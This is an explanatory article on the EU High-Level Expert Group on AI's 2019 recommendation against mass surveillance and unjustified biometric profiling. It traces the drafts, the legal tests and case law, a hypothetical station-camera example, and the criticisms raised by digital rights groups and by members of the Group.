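# The EU expert group's recommendation against AI-enabled mass surveillance and unjustified profiling

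## What the expert group wrote in 2018 and 2019

In June 2018 the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, appointed 52 independent experts to the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (the Group). On 26 June 2019 the Group published its *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, which advised governments to refrain from disproportionate and mass surveillance of individuals. Mass surveillance here means monitoring people in general rather than particular suspects. The Group also advised against unjustified tracking, profiling or nudging of people through biometric recognition, which uses faces, voices, gait or other bodily data to identify people, categorize them or infer their emotions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, and nudging means steering people's choices through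 how options or information are presented.

This advice had no legal force and came five years before the EU adopted its binding law on AI, the AI Act. The Group developed it through two earlier texts: a draft of its ethics guidelines, released for consultation on 18 December 2018 (the 2018 draft), and the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of 8 April 2019 (the Guidelines). Both discuss surveillance, but in different terms from each other and from the Recommendations.

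### The Group and its mandate

The Commission created the Group to support the AI strategy it had presented in April 2018. The strategy aimed to raise investment in AI, prepare for social and economic change, and secure an adequate ethical and legal framework. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the Group's work at the Commission, counted surveillance among the problems that called for such a framework. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she wrote that AI systems can enhance security but also serve as "a means of illegitimate surveillance".

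The Commission chose the members through an open call, looking for a balance of gender, age and geographic origin. By Smuha's count, they came from 28 countries, and 44% were women. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), a survey of AI policy around the world, describes the group as a mixture of academia, civil society and industry.

 

The Group's first task was to write the Guidelines for what it called AI practitioners, meaning the people and organisations that develop, deploy or use AI systems, other than as end users or consumers. Its second was to write the Recommendations to the EU institutions and the Member States on the policy measures they should adopt. This division largely explains why an instruction to governments came last. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) expressly left policymaking and regulation to the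 second task. It did address the Guidelines to governments too, but mainly because they also develop, deploy and use AI.

None of these texts is binding. The Group described its guidelines as "not legally binding" and not an official Commission document, and planned a way for organisations to endorse them voluntarily. It also published the 2018 draft on the understanding that individual members could hold different views on specific points, so not every sentence had the support of all 52. The Recommendations are also advice, which governments can disregard without breaking the law. Press coverage could obscure this, as when Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, introduced the Recommendations as a report that the Commission had released. The Commission's own page, *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), names the Group as the author.

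The Commission supported the work politically. On the day the Guidelines came out, it adopted a Communication, a formal policy statement, welcoming them. After the Recommendations came out, it extended the Group's mandate by a year. According to the European Commission, the Group used that year to turn the Guidelines into a self-assessment checklist and to apply the Recommendations to the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing, and its mandate ended in July 2020.

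### The 2018 draft: consent presumed absent

The 2018 draft discusses surveillance mostly in a section on "critical concerns raised by AI". The section's five parts cover identification without consent, covert AI systems, the scoring of citizens, lethal autonomous weapons, and longer-term concerns such as artificial consciousness. In an unusual notice above the list, the Group said its members had held "lively discussions", had not agreed on how far the listed areas raised concerns, and wanted the public's views. It added that it might later shorten or edit the list.

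It is hard to tell how much of this disagreement was about surveillance. The notice covers the whole list, and a separate notice describes the part on longer-term concerns as "highly controversial". Smuha likewise gives artificial general intelligence and artificial moral agents as the most blatant example of division, both among the members and among commenters on the draft.

The Group began Section 5.1, "Identification without Consent", by observing that AI lets public and private bodies identify individuals ever more efficiently. It called for "a proportionate use of control techniques" to uphold people's autonomy. It considered it crucial to distinguish identifying a person from tracing and tracking that person, and to distinguish targeted surveillance (monitoring a particular person or group for a stated reason) from mass surveillance. It did not say which of these practices were acceptable.

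Most of the section is about consent. The Group cited Article 6 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which requires a valid legal basis, such as consent, for processing personal data. It criticised how consent works online, where consumers agree "without consideration", and saw an ethical obligation to develop entirely new and practical ways for people to give verified consent to automatic identification. Its examples of the technology went well beyond matching a face to a name and included lie detection, automatic voice detection and the assessment of personality from micro-expressions, which are brief, involuntary facial movements.

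The Group also accepted that identification is sometimes desirable, for example in detecting fraud, money laundering or terrorist financing. But where neither existing law nor "the protection of core values" clearly warranted the technology, the Group said automatic identification raised strong legal and ethical concerns, "with the default assumption being that consent to identification has not been given". It applied the same reasoning to supposedly anonymous data that someone could link back to a person.

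This default would have worked much like a burden of proof. Under the 2018 draft, a shopping centre that scanned every visitor's face could not have treated their silence as agreement. It would have had to point to actual consent, to a law, or to a core value that clearly warranted the scanning. The last of these is a broad exception, since an operator could plausibly cite public safety as a core value. The consequence of failing the test was also mild, since the Group expressed strong concerns but did not propose a prohibition.

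Other parts of the 2018 draft contain early versions of what later became separate recommendations. In discussing individual freedom, the Group wrote that people need protection from surveillance, coercion, deception and manipulation. It also warned that AI products might steer people through "potentially manipulative" nudging, but it was referring to extreme personalisation and did not link this to biometric data.

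The Group's 2018 draft took two positions on scoring citizens. In a passage on citizens' rights, the Group wrote that government should never subject citizens to systematic scoring. But in section 5.3, on the general rating of people's "moral personality" or "ethical integrity" by public authorities, it wrote only that such scoring endangers freedom and autonomy, especially when it is disproportionate or lacks a legitimate purpose. For scoring in a limited domain, such as schools or driving licences, it asked for transparency and, ideally, a chance to opt out. The draft therefore contained one absolute rule for governments, against systematic scoring, but no equivalent for mass surveillance.

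### The Guidelines: a warrant in law

The consultation ran for six weeks and drew more than 500 comments, and the Group met representatives of the Member States on 22 January 2019. The final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), is dated 8 April. It kept the passage on identification but changed the heading to "Identifying and tracking individuals with AI". The new heading dropped the reference to consent and added tracking, which had been only one half of a distinction in the 2018 draft.

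The Group kept much of the 2018 draft's wording in the published guidelines. Biometric Update's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI published by European Commission* quotes the sentence on face recognition and "other involuntary methods of identification using biometric data", which is almost identical to the one in the draft. The Group also kept its distinctions between identification and tracking and between targeted and mass surveillance.

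The Group changed the rule for deciding hard cases. It dropped the presumption that people have not consented and instead required that existing law clearly warrant the use of such technologies. This may well have weakened the rule for private operators who rely on consent, because they no longer had to overcome that presumption. But the new rule was stricter in another respect, because the 2018 draft had accepted the protection of core values as an alternative to a legal warrant and the Guidelines did not. An authority that wanted to scan a crowd for public safety would now need a law that clearly allowed it.

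The Guidelines therefore also depend heavily on existing law. If a parliament passes a statute that clearly authorises face recognition across a city, the scheme meets the requirement of a warrant in law, and whether it is proportionate is a separate question. The Group still mentioned mass surveillance only to distinguish it from targeted surveillance. It described a concern for practitioners to consider and did not tell governments to refrain from anything.

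Gry Hasselbalch, a member of the Group and co-founder of DataEthics.eu, recalled that the heading for areas of high ethical risk had changed from "red lines", meaning uses ruled out altogether, to "critical concerns", and that critics had called the result "ethics washing". Hasselbalch (2019), in *EU High Level Expert Group on AI launches policy recommendations*, replied that the areas themselves had stayed in the text and that the label had never much worried her. The 2018 draft already used the heading "critical concerns", so the section must have been renamed before the public saw any version, and the consultation cannot have caused the change.

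### The Recommendations: an instruction to governments

Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High Level Working Group on AI*, a law firm's summary, describes the Group's Recommendations as addressed to policymakers and calling for 33 actions. The 33 recommendations are divided into numbered points, such as 4.1 or 29.3, which is why ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* refers to more than a hundred. On the day of publication, ALLAI, an organisation whose founders contributed to the text, listed the fifteen points it found most eye-catching. Four of them concern surveillance, scoring or biometric recognition, and they vary considerably in strength.

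On state surveillance, that list includes the instruction to "Refrain from disproportionate and mass surveillance of individuals", which both earlier texts lack. The Group's reason, quoted in VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019), was that governments may be strongly tempted to "secure society" with a pervasive AI-based surveillance system, which would be "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels". This warning is more guarded than the instruction because it does not specify how dangerous such a system would be at less extreme levels. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* nevertheless summarises the text as asking governments to commit not to engage in mass surveillance.

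The Group separately asked policymakers to "counter" commercial surveillance of individuals and society, including surveillance through "free" services that take users' data instead of money. Countering is a looser demand than refraining. A government can refrain from its own surveillance by deciding to stop, but to counter a company's surveillance it has to regulate, enforce the law or encourage other business models, and it can do any of these to a greater or lesser degree. The related proposals that VentureBeat picked out included following closely how institutions and businesses collect data.

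The Group went furthest on scoring, calling for a ban on AI-enabled mass-scale scoring of individuals. In its 2018 draft, it had been undecided between a flat rule and a set of conditions. Smart Cities Dive reports that the Group also called for clear, strict rules on surveillance for national security purposes. Such rules presuppose that some of this surveillance will continue, so the Group expected states to go on with it and wanted the law to confine it. How this fits with a commitment to refrain from mass surveillance depends on what counts as "mass" and as "disproportionate".

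The point on biometric recognition is in one sense the broadest, but the word "unjustified" leaves its limits the least clear. ALLAI shortens it to refraining from "unjustified personal, physical or mental tracking, identification, profiling through biometric recognition", omitting the advice on nudging. "Mental tracking" refers back to the lie detectors and personality assessments in the 2018 draft, so the advice covers attempts to read a person's state of mind as well as attempts to identify them. Because it includes nudging, it also covers using such readings to influence people. The 2018 draft treated biometric identification and manipulative nudging as separate concerns in separate chapters.

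Unlike the ban on scoring, this point leaves room for tracking and profiling that someone can justify, because it covers only the "unjustified" kind. It also differs from the test in the Guidelines, which was whether existing law clearly warranted the technology, since a justification could rest on purpose or necessity as well as law. In *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, the digital rights organisation Access Now took the passage as a request for further rules. It credited the Group with calling for stronger limits on the use of biometrics, but criticised the document as a whole for putting the uptake of AI first.

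The Group set a higher standard for children. Under point 4.1, which Hasselbalch quotes in full, Europe's children should grow up "untouched by unsolicited monitoring, profiling" and manipulation. They should have "a free unmonitored space of development" and, when they reach adulthood, a "clean slate" in place of the data that public or private bodies had stored about them. The test is whether the monitoring is unsolicited, which is easier to establish than whether it is unjustified. The point also covers public and private bodies together, whereas the advice on surveillance of the general population treats states and companies separately.

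The term "red lines" reappeared in the Recommendations. In point 29.3 the Group asked policymakers to set up a standing dialogue with affected stakeholders "to define red lines" and to discuss applications that might cause unacceptable harm. Hasselbalch notes that the text refers here to possible prohibition. The Group had by then proposed one ban itself, on mass-scale scoring, and it left the question of which other uses of AI the EU should rule out to this dialogue.

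## What counts as mass surveillance and unjustified profiling

Whether the Group's advice applies to a particular camera or database depends on how one defines its terms, and most of those terms are easy to confuse with related ones.

### Mass and targeted surveillance

Mass surveillance differs from targeted surveillance mainly in why the monitoring begins, and only loosely in how many people it reaches. *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance* (Jakubowska and Naranjo, 2020), a paper for the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), relies on two official definitions. The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, counts any monitoring as mass surveillance unless it targets a specific individual. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency describes untargeted use as surveillance that "starts without prior suspicion". If police follow 300 people and have grounds to suspect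 each of them, the surveillance is targeted. Using a camera to check the faces of 30 villagers at a public meeting, in case one of them is a wanted person, is mass surveillance.

Surveillance of a group is harder to classify. Suppose police monitor every supporter of a football club because some of them have fought at matches. The surveillance is targeted in the ordinary sense, because the police have a stated reason that concerns this group and not the public at large. But it is mass surveillance by the Council of Europe's definition, because the police have not singled out any individual.

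Neither kind requires AI. Jakubowska and Naranjo argue that mass surveillance has the same effect on rights whether an algorithm or a team of people reviews the footage, though they accept that AI may allow it on an unprecedented scale.

### Identifying, tracking and categorising

Identifying a person means picking them out from a larger set, usually by matching their face or fingerprints to a record. Tracking a person means following them across time and place. Either can happen without the other. A passport gate identifies a traveller once and need not record where they go next. A shopping centre can assign a number to a stranger's face and follow them from shop to shop without learning their name, though a single card payment could then link a name to the whole route.

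Categorisation is different again, because the operator wants to know what someone is like. The AI Now Institute (2023), a research organisation, describes systems that purportedly infer demographic characteristics, emotional states and personality traits from bodily data. It uses the historian Jane Caplan's summary of the change, from "What person is that?" to "What type of person is that?"

Emotion inference is the least reliable form of profiling, because there is no record of a person's inner state to check the result against. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Rights*, written for the Council of Europe, Muller (2020) found no sound scientific evidence that a face, gait, voice or heart rate accurately reveals what a person feels. Citing a 2019 research review, she wrote that such systems can at most recognise how an observer would interpret the person's expression. Muller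 is a founder of ALLAI and contributed to the Recommendations.

The distinction between identifying and categorising also matters legally. The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data, obtained by technical processing of bodily or behavioural characteristics, that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person. Muller points out that the identification requirement may exclude systems that only assess how pupils behave in class, or sort people into risk groups to set their insurance premiums. Even when data meet this definition, the digital rights organisation SHARE Foundation (2024) explains, EU law treats them as sensitive only if the purpose of using them is unique identification.

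A system that estimates stress from a shopper's pulse may produce no biometric data if the reading is too crude to single anyone out. A system that estimates mood from a detailed map of the face may well produce biometric data, because the map could identify the person. But if the operator never uses the map to identify anyone, the stricter rules for sensitive data would not apply merely because the data is biometric.

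Both systems may still fall under the GDPR. Data about someone the operator could identify are personal data and need a lawful basis, and data that reveal a person's health or ethnic origin are sensitive. The Group's advice is wider than the GDPR's definition because it refers to "mental tracking". *EU law and emotion data* (2023) describes a similar widening in a draft of the AI Act, which used the separate term "biometric-based data" for signals such as facial expressions, pulse and voice.

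### Profiling, scoring and nudging

Article 4(4) of the GDPR gives examples of what profiling may evaluate or predict, including a person's health, performance at work, reliability and movements. Scoring places people on a scale, so that an authority or company can rank them or apply a cut-off. A retailer that predicts which customers are pregnant has profiled them without scoring them. Penalty points on a driving licence are a score but barely a profile, since they only count past offences. The Group called such scoring "purely descriptive" in its 2018 draft. Many systems, such as those that rate the risk of fraud, both profile and score people. The distinction matters because the Group's advice was stricter on scoring than on profiling.

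Nudging shades into manipulation in much the same way. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level nudges its customers, who can see what is on offer and still choose cake. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement, for example by deceiving them or exploiting a moment of weakness. Biometric recognition makes it easier to move from nudging to manipulation. A screen that shows every passer-by the same loan offer is at most a nudge, but one that shows the offer when a camera detects that someone is exhausted exploits that person's condition.

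It is less clear what would justify any of these practices. Muller's report contains a clue, because it repeats much of the Group's wording a year later. She listed biometric tracking, profiling, scoring and nudging among the uses that might call for a ban, a moratorium or strong restrictions, but left out the word "unjustified". She allowed exceptions for purposes such as medical diagnosis or national security, if the use is evidence-based, necessary and proportionate and takes place in a controlled environment. On this account, the practices are unjustified until someone shows otherwise. But this was one contributor's later view, and the Group may have meant something looser.

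### Two readings of "disproportionate and mass surveillance"

The recommendation that governments refrain from "disproportionate and mass surveillance of individuals" could apply to all disproportionate surveillance and all mass surveillance. It could also be read more narrowly, as applying only to mass surveillance that is disproportionate.

A government that followed the advice could not scan every face in a railway station under the broad reading, however good its reasons, but it could under the narrow reading if it showed that the scanning was proportionate. Oddly, the narrow reading would not cover excessive surveillance of a single suspect, although human rights law already forbids it.

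Press reports differed on whether the Group had recommended a ban on using AI for mass surveillance. A news article on Access Now's site, *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts*, said it had. Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019) said the Group had recommended a ban on scoring but only "limits" on mass surveillance.

The grammar favours the broad reading, because the Group would more naturally have written "disproportionate mass surveillance", without the "and", if it had meant only the disproportionate kind. The earlier drafts give this reading some support, since there was little point in insisting on the difference between targeted and mass surveillance if both were to face the same test.

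The surrounding text, however, favours the narrow reading. The warning about "extreme levels" that VentureBeat quoted implies that the danger is a matter of degree, and the Group used the word "ban" only for scoring. Its request for strict rules on national security surveillance is weaker evidence, because those rules might concern only targeted surveillance. The Group probably meant that there should be a strong presumption against mass surveillance, but that a state could still rebut it.

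The two readings would have almost the same effect if mass surveillance were always disproportionate. Human Rights Watch (2014) took this position when it urged the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to call mass surveillance "an inherently disproportionate interference with human rights". The High Commissioner, Navi Pillay, was more cautious. In her report, quoted in Scoop's *Pillay*, she put the onus on governments to show that surveillance is necessary and proportionate, and concluded that bulk programmes "may" be arbitrary even when they serve a legitimate aim. If she was right, the difference between the two readings depends largely on how a court tests for proportionality.

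### The test and the case law

Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights sets the conditions for limiting a right such as privacy or the protection of personal data. With the courts' own elaboration of proportionality, there are six steps:

1. The law must provide for the limitation, clearly enough for people to foresee when it applies.
2. The limitation must respect the essence of the right, a core that no aim can outweigh.
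3. It must serve an objective of general interest or protect the rights of others.
4. It must be suitable, meaning that it actually helps to achieve the objective.
5. It must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would do the job about as well.
6. The benefit must be in proportion to the harm to people's rights.

A measure has to pass every step. The necessity step is stricter for police use of biometric data, because the EU's data protection directive for law enforcement allows such processing only where it is "strictly necessary".

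The EU Court of Justice has mostly applied the test to bulk retention of communications data (records of who contacted whom, when and from where). In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep such records on practically everyone for at least six months. The Court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate objective and that the records could help. It also held that the directive left the essence of privacy intact, because companies did not keep the content of messages. But the directive failed the necessity requirement because it covered "all persons and all means of electronic communication" without differentiation or exception, including people with no link to serious crime. The Court added that the measure was likely to make people feel their private lives were under constant surveillance.

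A year later, in *Schrems*, the Court went further and held that legislation giving public authorities generalised access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. Such legislation fails at the second step, so a state cannot justify it by citing how serious the threat is.

In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about French and Belgian surveillance laws, the Court confirmed that states may not require general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data, even to fight serious crime. But it allowed such retention where a state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The retention order must last no longer than strictly necessary, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. The Court also allowed retention targeted at certain categories of people or certain areas,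 and general retention of the IP addresses assigned to the source of an internet connection, for a limited period.

Jakubowska and Naranjo overstated the Court's position when they wrote, five months earlier, that EU law prohibits mass surveillance. The Court treats indiscriminate collection as unlawful for most purposes but lawful for a few, which is close to the narrow reading of the Group's phrase. Jakubowska and Naranjo also argued that constant and indiscriminate facial recognition violates the essence of privacy. This argument requires an analogy with message content, which is plausible for a system that logs everyone's movements across a city but harder to sustain for a camera that compares each face with a short list and deletes it within a second.

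### A worked example: the station camera

In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people pass through a railway station each day, and 10 of them are on a police watchlist. A camera compares every face with the list. It detects 90% of the people on the list and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of everyone else.

| Per day | System as described | Perfect accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 100,000 | 100,000 |
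| Listed people detected | 9 | 10 |
| Listed people missed | 1 | 0 |
| False alerts | about 100 | 0 |
| Unlisted people scanned | 99,990 | 99,990 |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 11 in every 12 alerts are wrong, because almost everyone who walks past is not on the list. The share of correct alerts would rise if the police lengthened the list. With 1,000 listed people among the travellers, the same camera would produce 900 true alerts and 99 false ones. But the software would be no better, and the state would be looking for a hundred times as many people.

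The scheme is mass surveillance by the definitions above, although the police are looking for only the 10 people on the list. The camera has to process everyone's face to find them, and the other 99,990 people are under no suspicion. Scanning them also interferes with their privacy, even if the system deletes the images of their faces at once, because the European Court of Human Rights, as Muller notes, treats brief capture and processing as an interference too.

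To pass the first step of the test, the police would need a law that states clearly who may go on the list and where cameras may operate. The essence of the right is probably safe if the system deletes non-matches immediately, but much less safe if it stores them to build a record of people's journeys. The strength of the objective depends on who is on the list, since finding suspected murderers is a far stronger aim than finding people with unpaid fines. The camera also passes the suitability step, which is easy to pass, because it finds nine people.

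Necessity is the hardest step. The police would have to explain why they could not give officers photographs of the 10 suspects, or switch the camera on only when they had information that one of them was about to travel. Even if they explained this, the final step would require them to weigh nine detections against about 100 false alerts and the scanning of everyone else.

British judges have considered a real system of this kind, though under the European Convention on Human Rights rather than the EU Charter. Muller reports that the High Court in Cardiff accepted that police facial recognition affects private life but found its use proportionate. The Court of Appeal overturned the judgment in August 2020 because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to list and where to use the cameras. But it agreed with the High Court on proportionality, reasoning that a very slight intrusion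 does not become more serious because many other people experience it too. This is hard to reconcile with *Digital Rights Ireland*, where the directive's coverage of almost the entire population counted heavily against it. Whether small intrusions add up may be the most important question about the station camera, and the two courts' reasoning supports opposite answers.

Perfect accuracy would end wrongful stops, which are the most visible harm, and make the camera more useful to the police, but it would not change the last row of the table or the objection on necessity. The directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* failed without any need to show that the retained phone records were wrong. Jakubowska and Naranjo argue that a fully accurate system "can be even worse", because it is more effective at singling out groups whom nobody suspects of a crime. That depends on who controls the list. If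 the list is short and a judge supervises it, a perfect camera is clearly better than a faulty one.

### Three further cases

After a stabbing, police might run a suspect's photograph against stored footage from nearby cameras. The software has to compare the photograph with every face in the recordings, even though the search starts from suspicion of one person. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* finds no salient difference in human rights terms between live and retrospective identification, and argues that retrospective identification can be worse because it lets authorities see where people went in the past. This is a good argument against searching a month of footage from an entire city, which would amount to tracking. It is weaker against searching footage of one station platform for the half hour around the attack, which a judge could authorise and limit in advance. Keeping the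 footage needs a separate justification, because the cameras recorded everyone before there was any crime to investigate.

Of the three cases, the clearest example of unjustified profiling is a shop where a camera above a shelf estimates each customer's mood and a screen adjusts its offers to match. The shop identifies nobody, so the GDPR's stricter rules on biometric data may not apply. Yet it monitors everyone who walks past, infers their state of mind and uses the result to influence what they buy. The Group's advice covers both the inference and the nudging. Article 52(1) is about limits that public authorities place on rights, so a shop would face similar questions mainly through the GDPR's requirement of a lawful basis. Its case would be weak even on suitability, because Muller found the underlying science unsound, and its aim is only to sell more. A customer who chose to switch on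 such a feature in an app would be in a different position, because they could refuse it and still use the shop.

A welfare agency might analyse every benefit claimant's records and flag those who resemble past fraudsters. The programme uses no biometric data, so only the expert group's advice on surveillance and scoring could apply. The welfare agency has a reason for the programme but does not suspect any particular claimant, so the programme is mass surveillance under the Fundamental Rights Agency's description. It is also profiling and, if it produces a risk score, large-scale scoring within a single domain. Muller objects that people come under suspicion in such systems because of characteristics they share with others, such as an address or a nationality, rather than anything they have done.

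She also cites a 2020 Dutch ruling against a law that let public bodies use AI to predict benefit fraud. The case concerned a system called SyRI. The District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the law did not strike a fair balance with private life, partly because outsiders could not verify how the system assessed risk.

A simpler programme would probably pass. If the agency only compared each claimant's declared income with tax records, it would still check everyone without suspicion, but it would use little data, apply the same rule to all and produce results that claimants could easily contest. Anyone who prefers the broad reading of the Group's phrase must either give up such routine checks or explain why they are not surveillance.

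## The arguments for and against the recommendation

The Group defended its advice with little more than a warning that governments might be tempted to "secure society" through pervasive surveillance. Digital rights organisations have since developed a fuller argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI makes it cheap to watch everyone.
2. People who think they may be under observation change their behaviour, even if nobody misuses the data.
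3. This change harms personal autonomy, freedom of assembly and democratic debate.
4. Existing law does not prevent it.
5. Governments should therefore bind themselves not to do it.

Nothing in the argument depends on faulty software or dishonest officials, so neither better accuracy nor better training would answer it.

### The evidence for each step

Jakubowska and Naranjo attribute the spread of biometric systems largely to public funding and to advances in machine learning, which made it cheaper to analyse footage on a large scale. By May 2020, they had counted at least 15 European countries that had experimented with such systems in public spaces. In a recent trial, British Transport Police spent £320,786 to scan more than half a million faces at railway stations, or less than 65 pence per face (Carter, 2026, *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London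 trial*).

The same trial also shows the limits of the savings. The sum covered police staffing as well as equipment hire, and came to about £17,800 for each of the 18 deployments. AI has made watching people much cheaper than sending officers to respond, and a force that wanted to stop suspects all over a city would soon run out of officers. But a system that only records where people go needs no officers on the street, so staffing costs do least to limit tracking, which is the more intrusive practice.

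The classic statement of the second premise comes from a 1983 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court on a national census. In the passage that Jakubowska and Naranjo quote, the court reasoned that people who wonder whether the state records unusual behaviour "will try not to come to attention in this way". Someone who expects officials to register attendance at a meeting may stay at home. The EU Court of Justice relied on similar reasoning in *Digital Rights Ireland*. Both courts inferred how people were likely to think and did not measure the effect.

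Researchers have measured the chilling effect of surveillance on internet use. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views fell abruptly, by roughly 20 to 30% depending on the measure. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* examined Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries over the same period. People became less likely to search for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

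Both studies support the claim that awareness of surveillance is enough to change lawful behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence about cameras. They recorded what people read in private after a sudden and very public revelation, whereas a commuter passes the same camera every morning and may stop noticing it. Jakubowska and Naranjo warn that people will censor their own thoughts, words and actions in the long term, but also that they will come to accept constant observation as normal. If people do come to accept it, the chilling effect may fade, and the case against surveillance would have to rest on the loss of privacy itself.

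Whether changed behaviour is harmful depends on what people stop doing. The German court thought the damage extended beyond the individual, because a free democracy relies on citizens who are willing to act and take part. This argument is most convincing for demonstrations, where the conduct is lawful and its effect depends on how many people take part. Clément Voule, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of assembly, called in 2019 for a prohibition on indiscriminate surveillance of people exercising that right. The argument is less convincing where a camera deters only thieves.

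Fear of crime also keeps people away from public places. Transport for London defends face recognition at stations partly by arguing that experiences of sexual harassment shape how women and girls travel. If the cameras reduced harassment, some passengers would gain freedom of movement even though others lost their anonymity. Defending the third premise therefore requires comparing the two effects, which neither side has done.

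Jakubowska and Naranjo believe European law already forbids biometric mass surveillance, so on the fourth premise they have to explain why states still deploy it. They blame inconsistent national rules, underfunded data protection authorities and a lack of prior impact assessments. In one of their examples, the law worked. In 2019 a regional authority in southern France wanted to use face recognition at the entrances of two high schools, with the consent of pupils and parents. The French data protection authority objected that identity badges would serve the same purpose less intrusively, and a court in Marseille ruled against the scheme in 2020. Pupils could not freely consent, because the school had power over them.

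If enforcement is the problem, giving regulators more money might achieve more than making another commitment. The best answer is that a flat prohibition is easier to enforce, because a regulator only has to establish what a camera does, rather than gather the evidence about each camera that a proportionality test requires.

One argument for governments binding themselves is that surveillance powers grow. Jakubowska and Naranjo point to communications data, which states began collecting to find terrorists and later used against crimes such as burglary. They also cite Poland's mandatory quarantine app of 2020, under which police visited the home of anyone who failed to send a selfie within 20 minutes of an alert. A rule made before an emergency might hold when the emergency makes such measures attractive. But a government can withdraw a promise made only to itself, so the argument, if sound,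 supports legislation that courts can enforce, which is more than the Group's instruction to "refrain" required.

### Objections from inside the Group

At least three members of the Group publicly criticised its work as too weak. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was assigned to draft red lines with Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the two ran several workshops and drew up a list that included citizen scoring and the automated identification of people by face recognition. Industry representatives then pressed the Group to delete the term "red lines". Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, chiefly blamed the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment. Pachl also dismissed non-binding guidelines as "far too little" and wanted the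 debate to turn to legislation.

In slides for a seminar at the European Parliament in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) complained that the Guidelines no longer contained any non-negotiable red lines, and said that in some situations no trade-off is ethically acceptable. This matters for the advice on surveillance. If scanning a whole population is one of those situations, it is a mistake to ask whether the scanning is "disproportionate", because the question implies that a large enough benefit could justify it.

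He also accused companies and politicians of "ethics washing", meaning that they cultivated ethical debate to delay or replace regulation. But in an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the Guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud" but also the best document in the world on the subject.

Metzinger was criticising the Guidelines. The Recommendations, which followed in June, only partly met his objection. They called for a ban on scoring, which was on his list, but left automated identification open to negotiation.

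His explanation that industry dominated the Group also fits the June text less well. His slides list 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Klöver and Fanta include lobby associations and count 26 industry representatives, exactly half of the 52 members. Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI* slightly overstates this as a majority. The same Group later told governments to refrain from mass surveillance, in a document that Pachl and the head of Digitaleurope shared responsibility for drafting. Companies may have had less reason to resist limits on the state than on their own products.

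Fanny Hidvegi of Access Now, also a member of the Group, criticised the June text itself. She said Europe needed "clarity on safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms" rather than more AI in every sector. Access Now therefore objected that the document put uptake first, but welcomed the call to ban scoring.

A defender could reply that the Commission had also asked for investment advice, and that a government can buy software for hospitals and still refuse to scan crowds. That is true, but a police force that buys face recognition also adds to the public sector's uptake of AI, and when a text urges both uptake and restraint, officials can cite whichever half suits them. Access Now's *The design, development, and deployment of AI systems in the EU* proposes resolving this conflict by promoting AI only where there is clear evidence of benefit, balanced against possible harm. It also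 demands a moratorium on face recognition that enables mass surveillance, and extra protection against behavioural analysis that does not identify individuals.

### Power and infrastructure

In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (2020), Michael Veale, a digital policy lecturer at University College London, finds significant deficits in how the Group framed the issues and in the expertise and interests it represented. He also faults the Group for failing to acknowledge the power and infrastructure that underpin modern information economies. He told MIT Technology Review that the Group's report was lacklustre and that it was considered "heavily captured by industry".

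Infrastructure matters because a state can benefit from a surveillance system it did not build. Clearview AI, an American company, collected photographs of faces from social media and sold access to the police. An officer who looks up one suspect in such a database is conducting a targeted search, so the officer's government could say it had refrained from mass surveillance, even though the company had already done the mass collection.

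The Group's separate and looser advice to "counter" commercial surveillance left room for a government to obtain from companies data that it should not collect itself. Closing that gap would require rules on what data authorities may buy and what data companies may hold. Veale's criticism is compatible with the recommendation, because a government could follow the Group's advice fully and still leave most of the capacity for surveillance under companies' control.

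### The demand for a complete ban

Jakubowska and Naranjo object to balancing itself. They want the EU to stop all biometric processing in publicly accessible spaces that has "the effect or potential effect" of establishing mass surveillance, regardless of who runs it or why. Their definition of such spaces includes hospitals, shopping centres and parts of the internet. The ban would not cover unlocking one's own phone, and the police could still carry out targeted identity checks under clear laws. In a submission to the EU's data protection board, EDRi (2022) repeated the demand for a full prohibition on untargeted police use.

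Supporters of the recommendation make two main arguments. The first is that untargeted scanning is so intrusive that it can never be the least intrusive option, so it always fails the necessity test. The second is that human dignity is inviolable under the EU Charter, so a state cannot weigh it against security. They say a camera that checks every passer-by places everyone in a perpetual police line-up.

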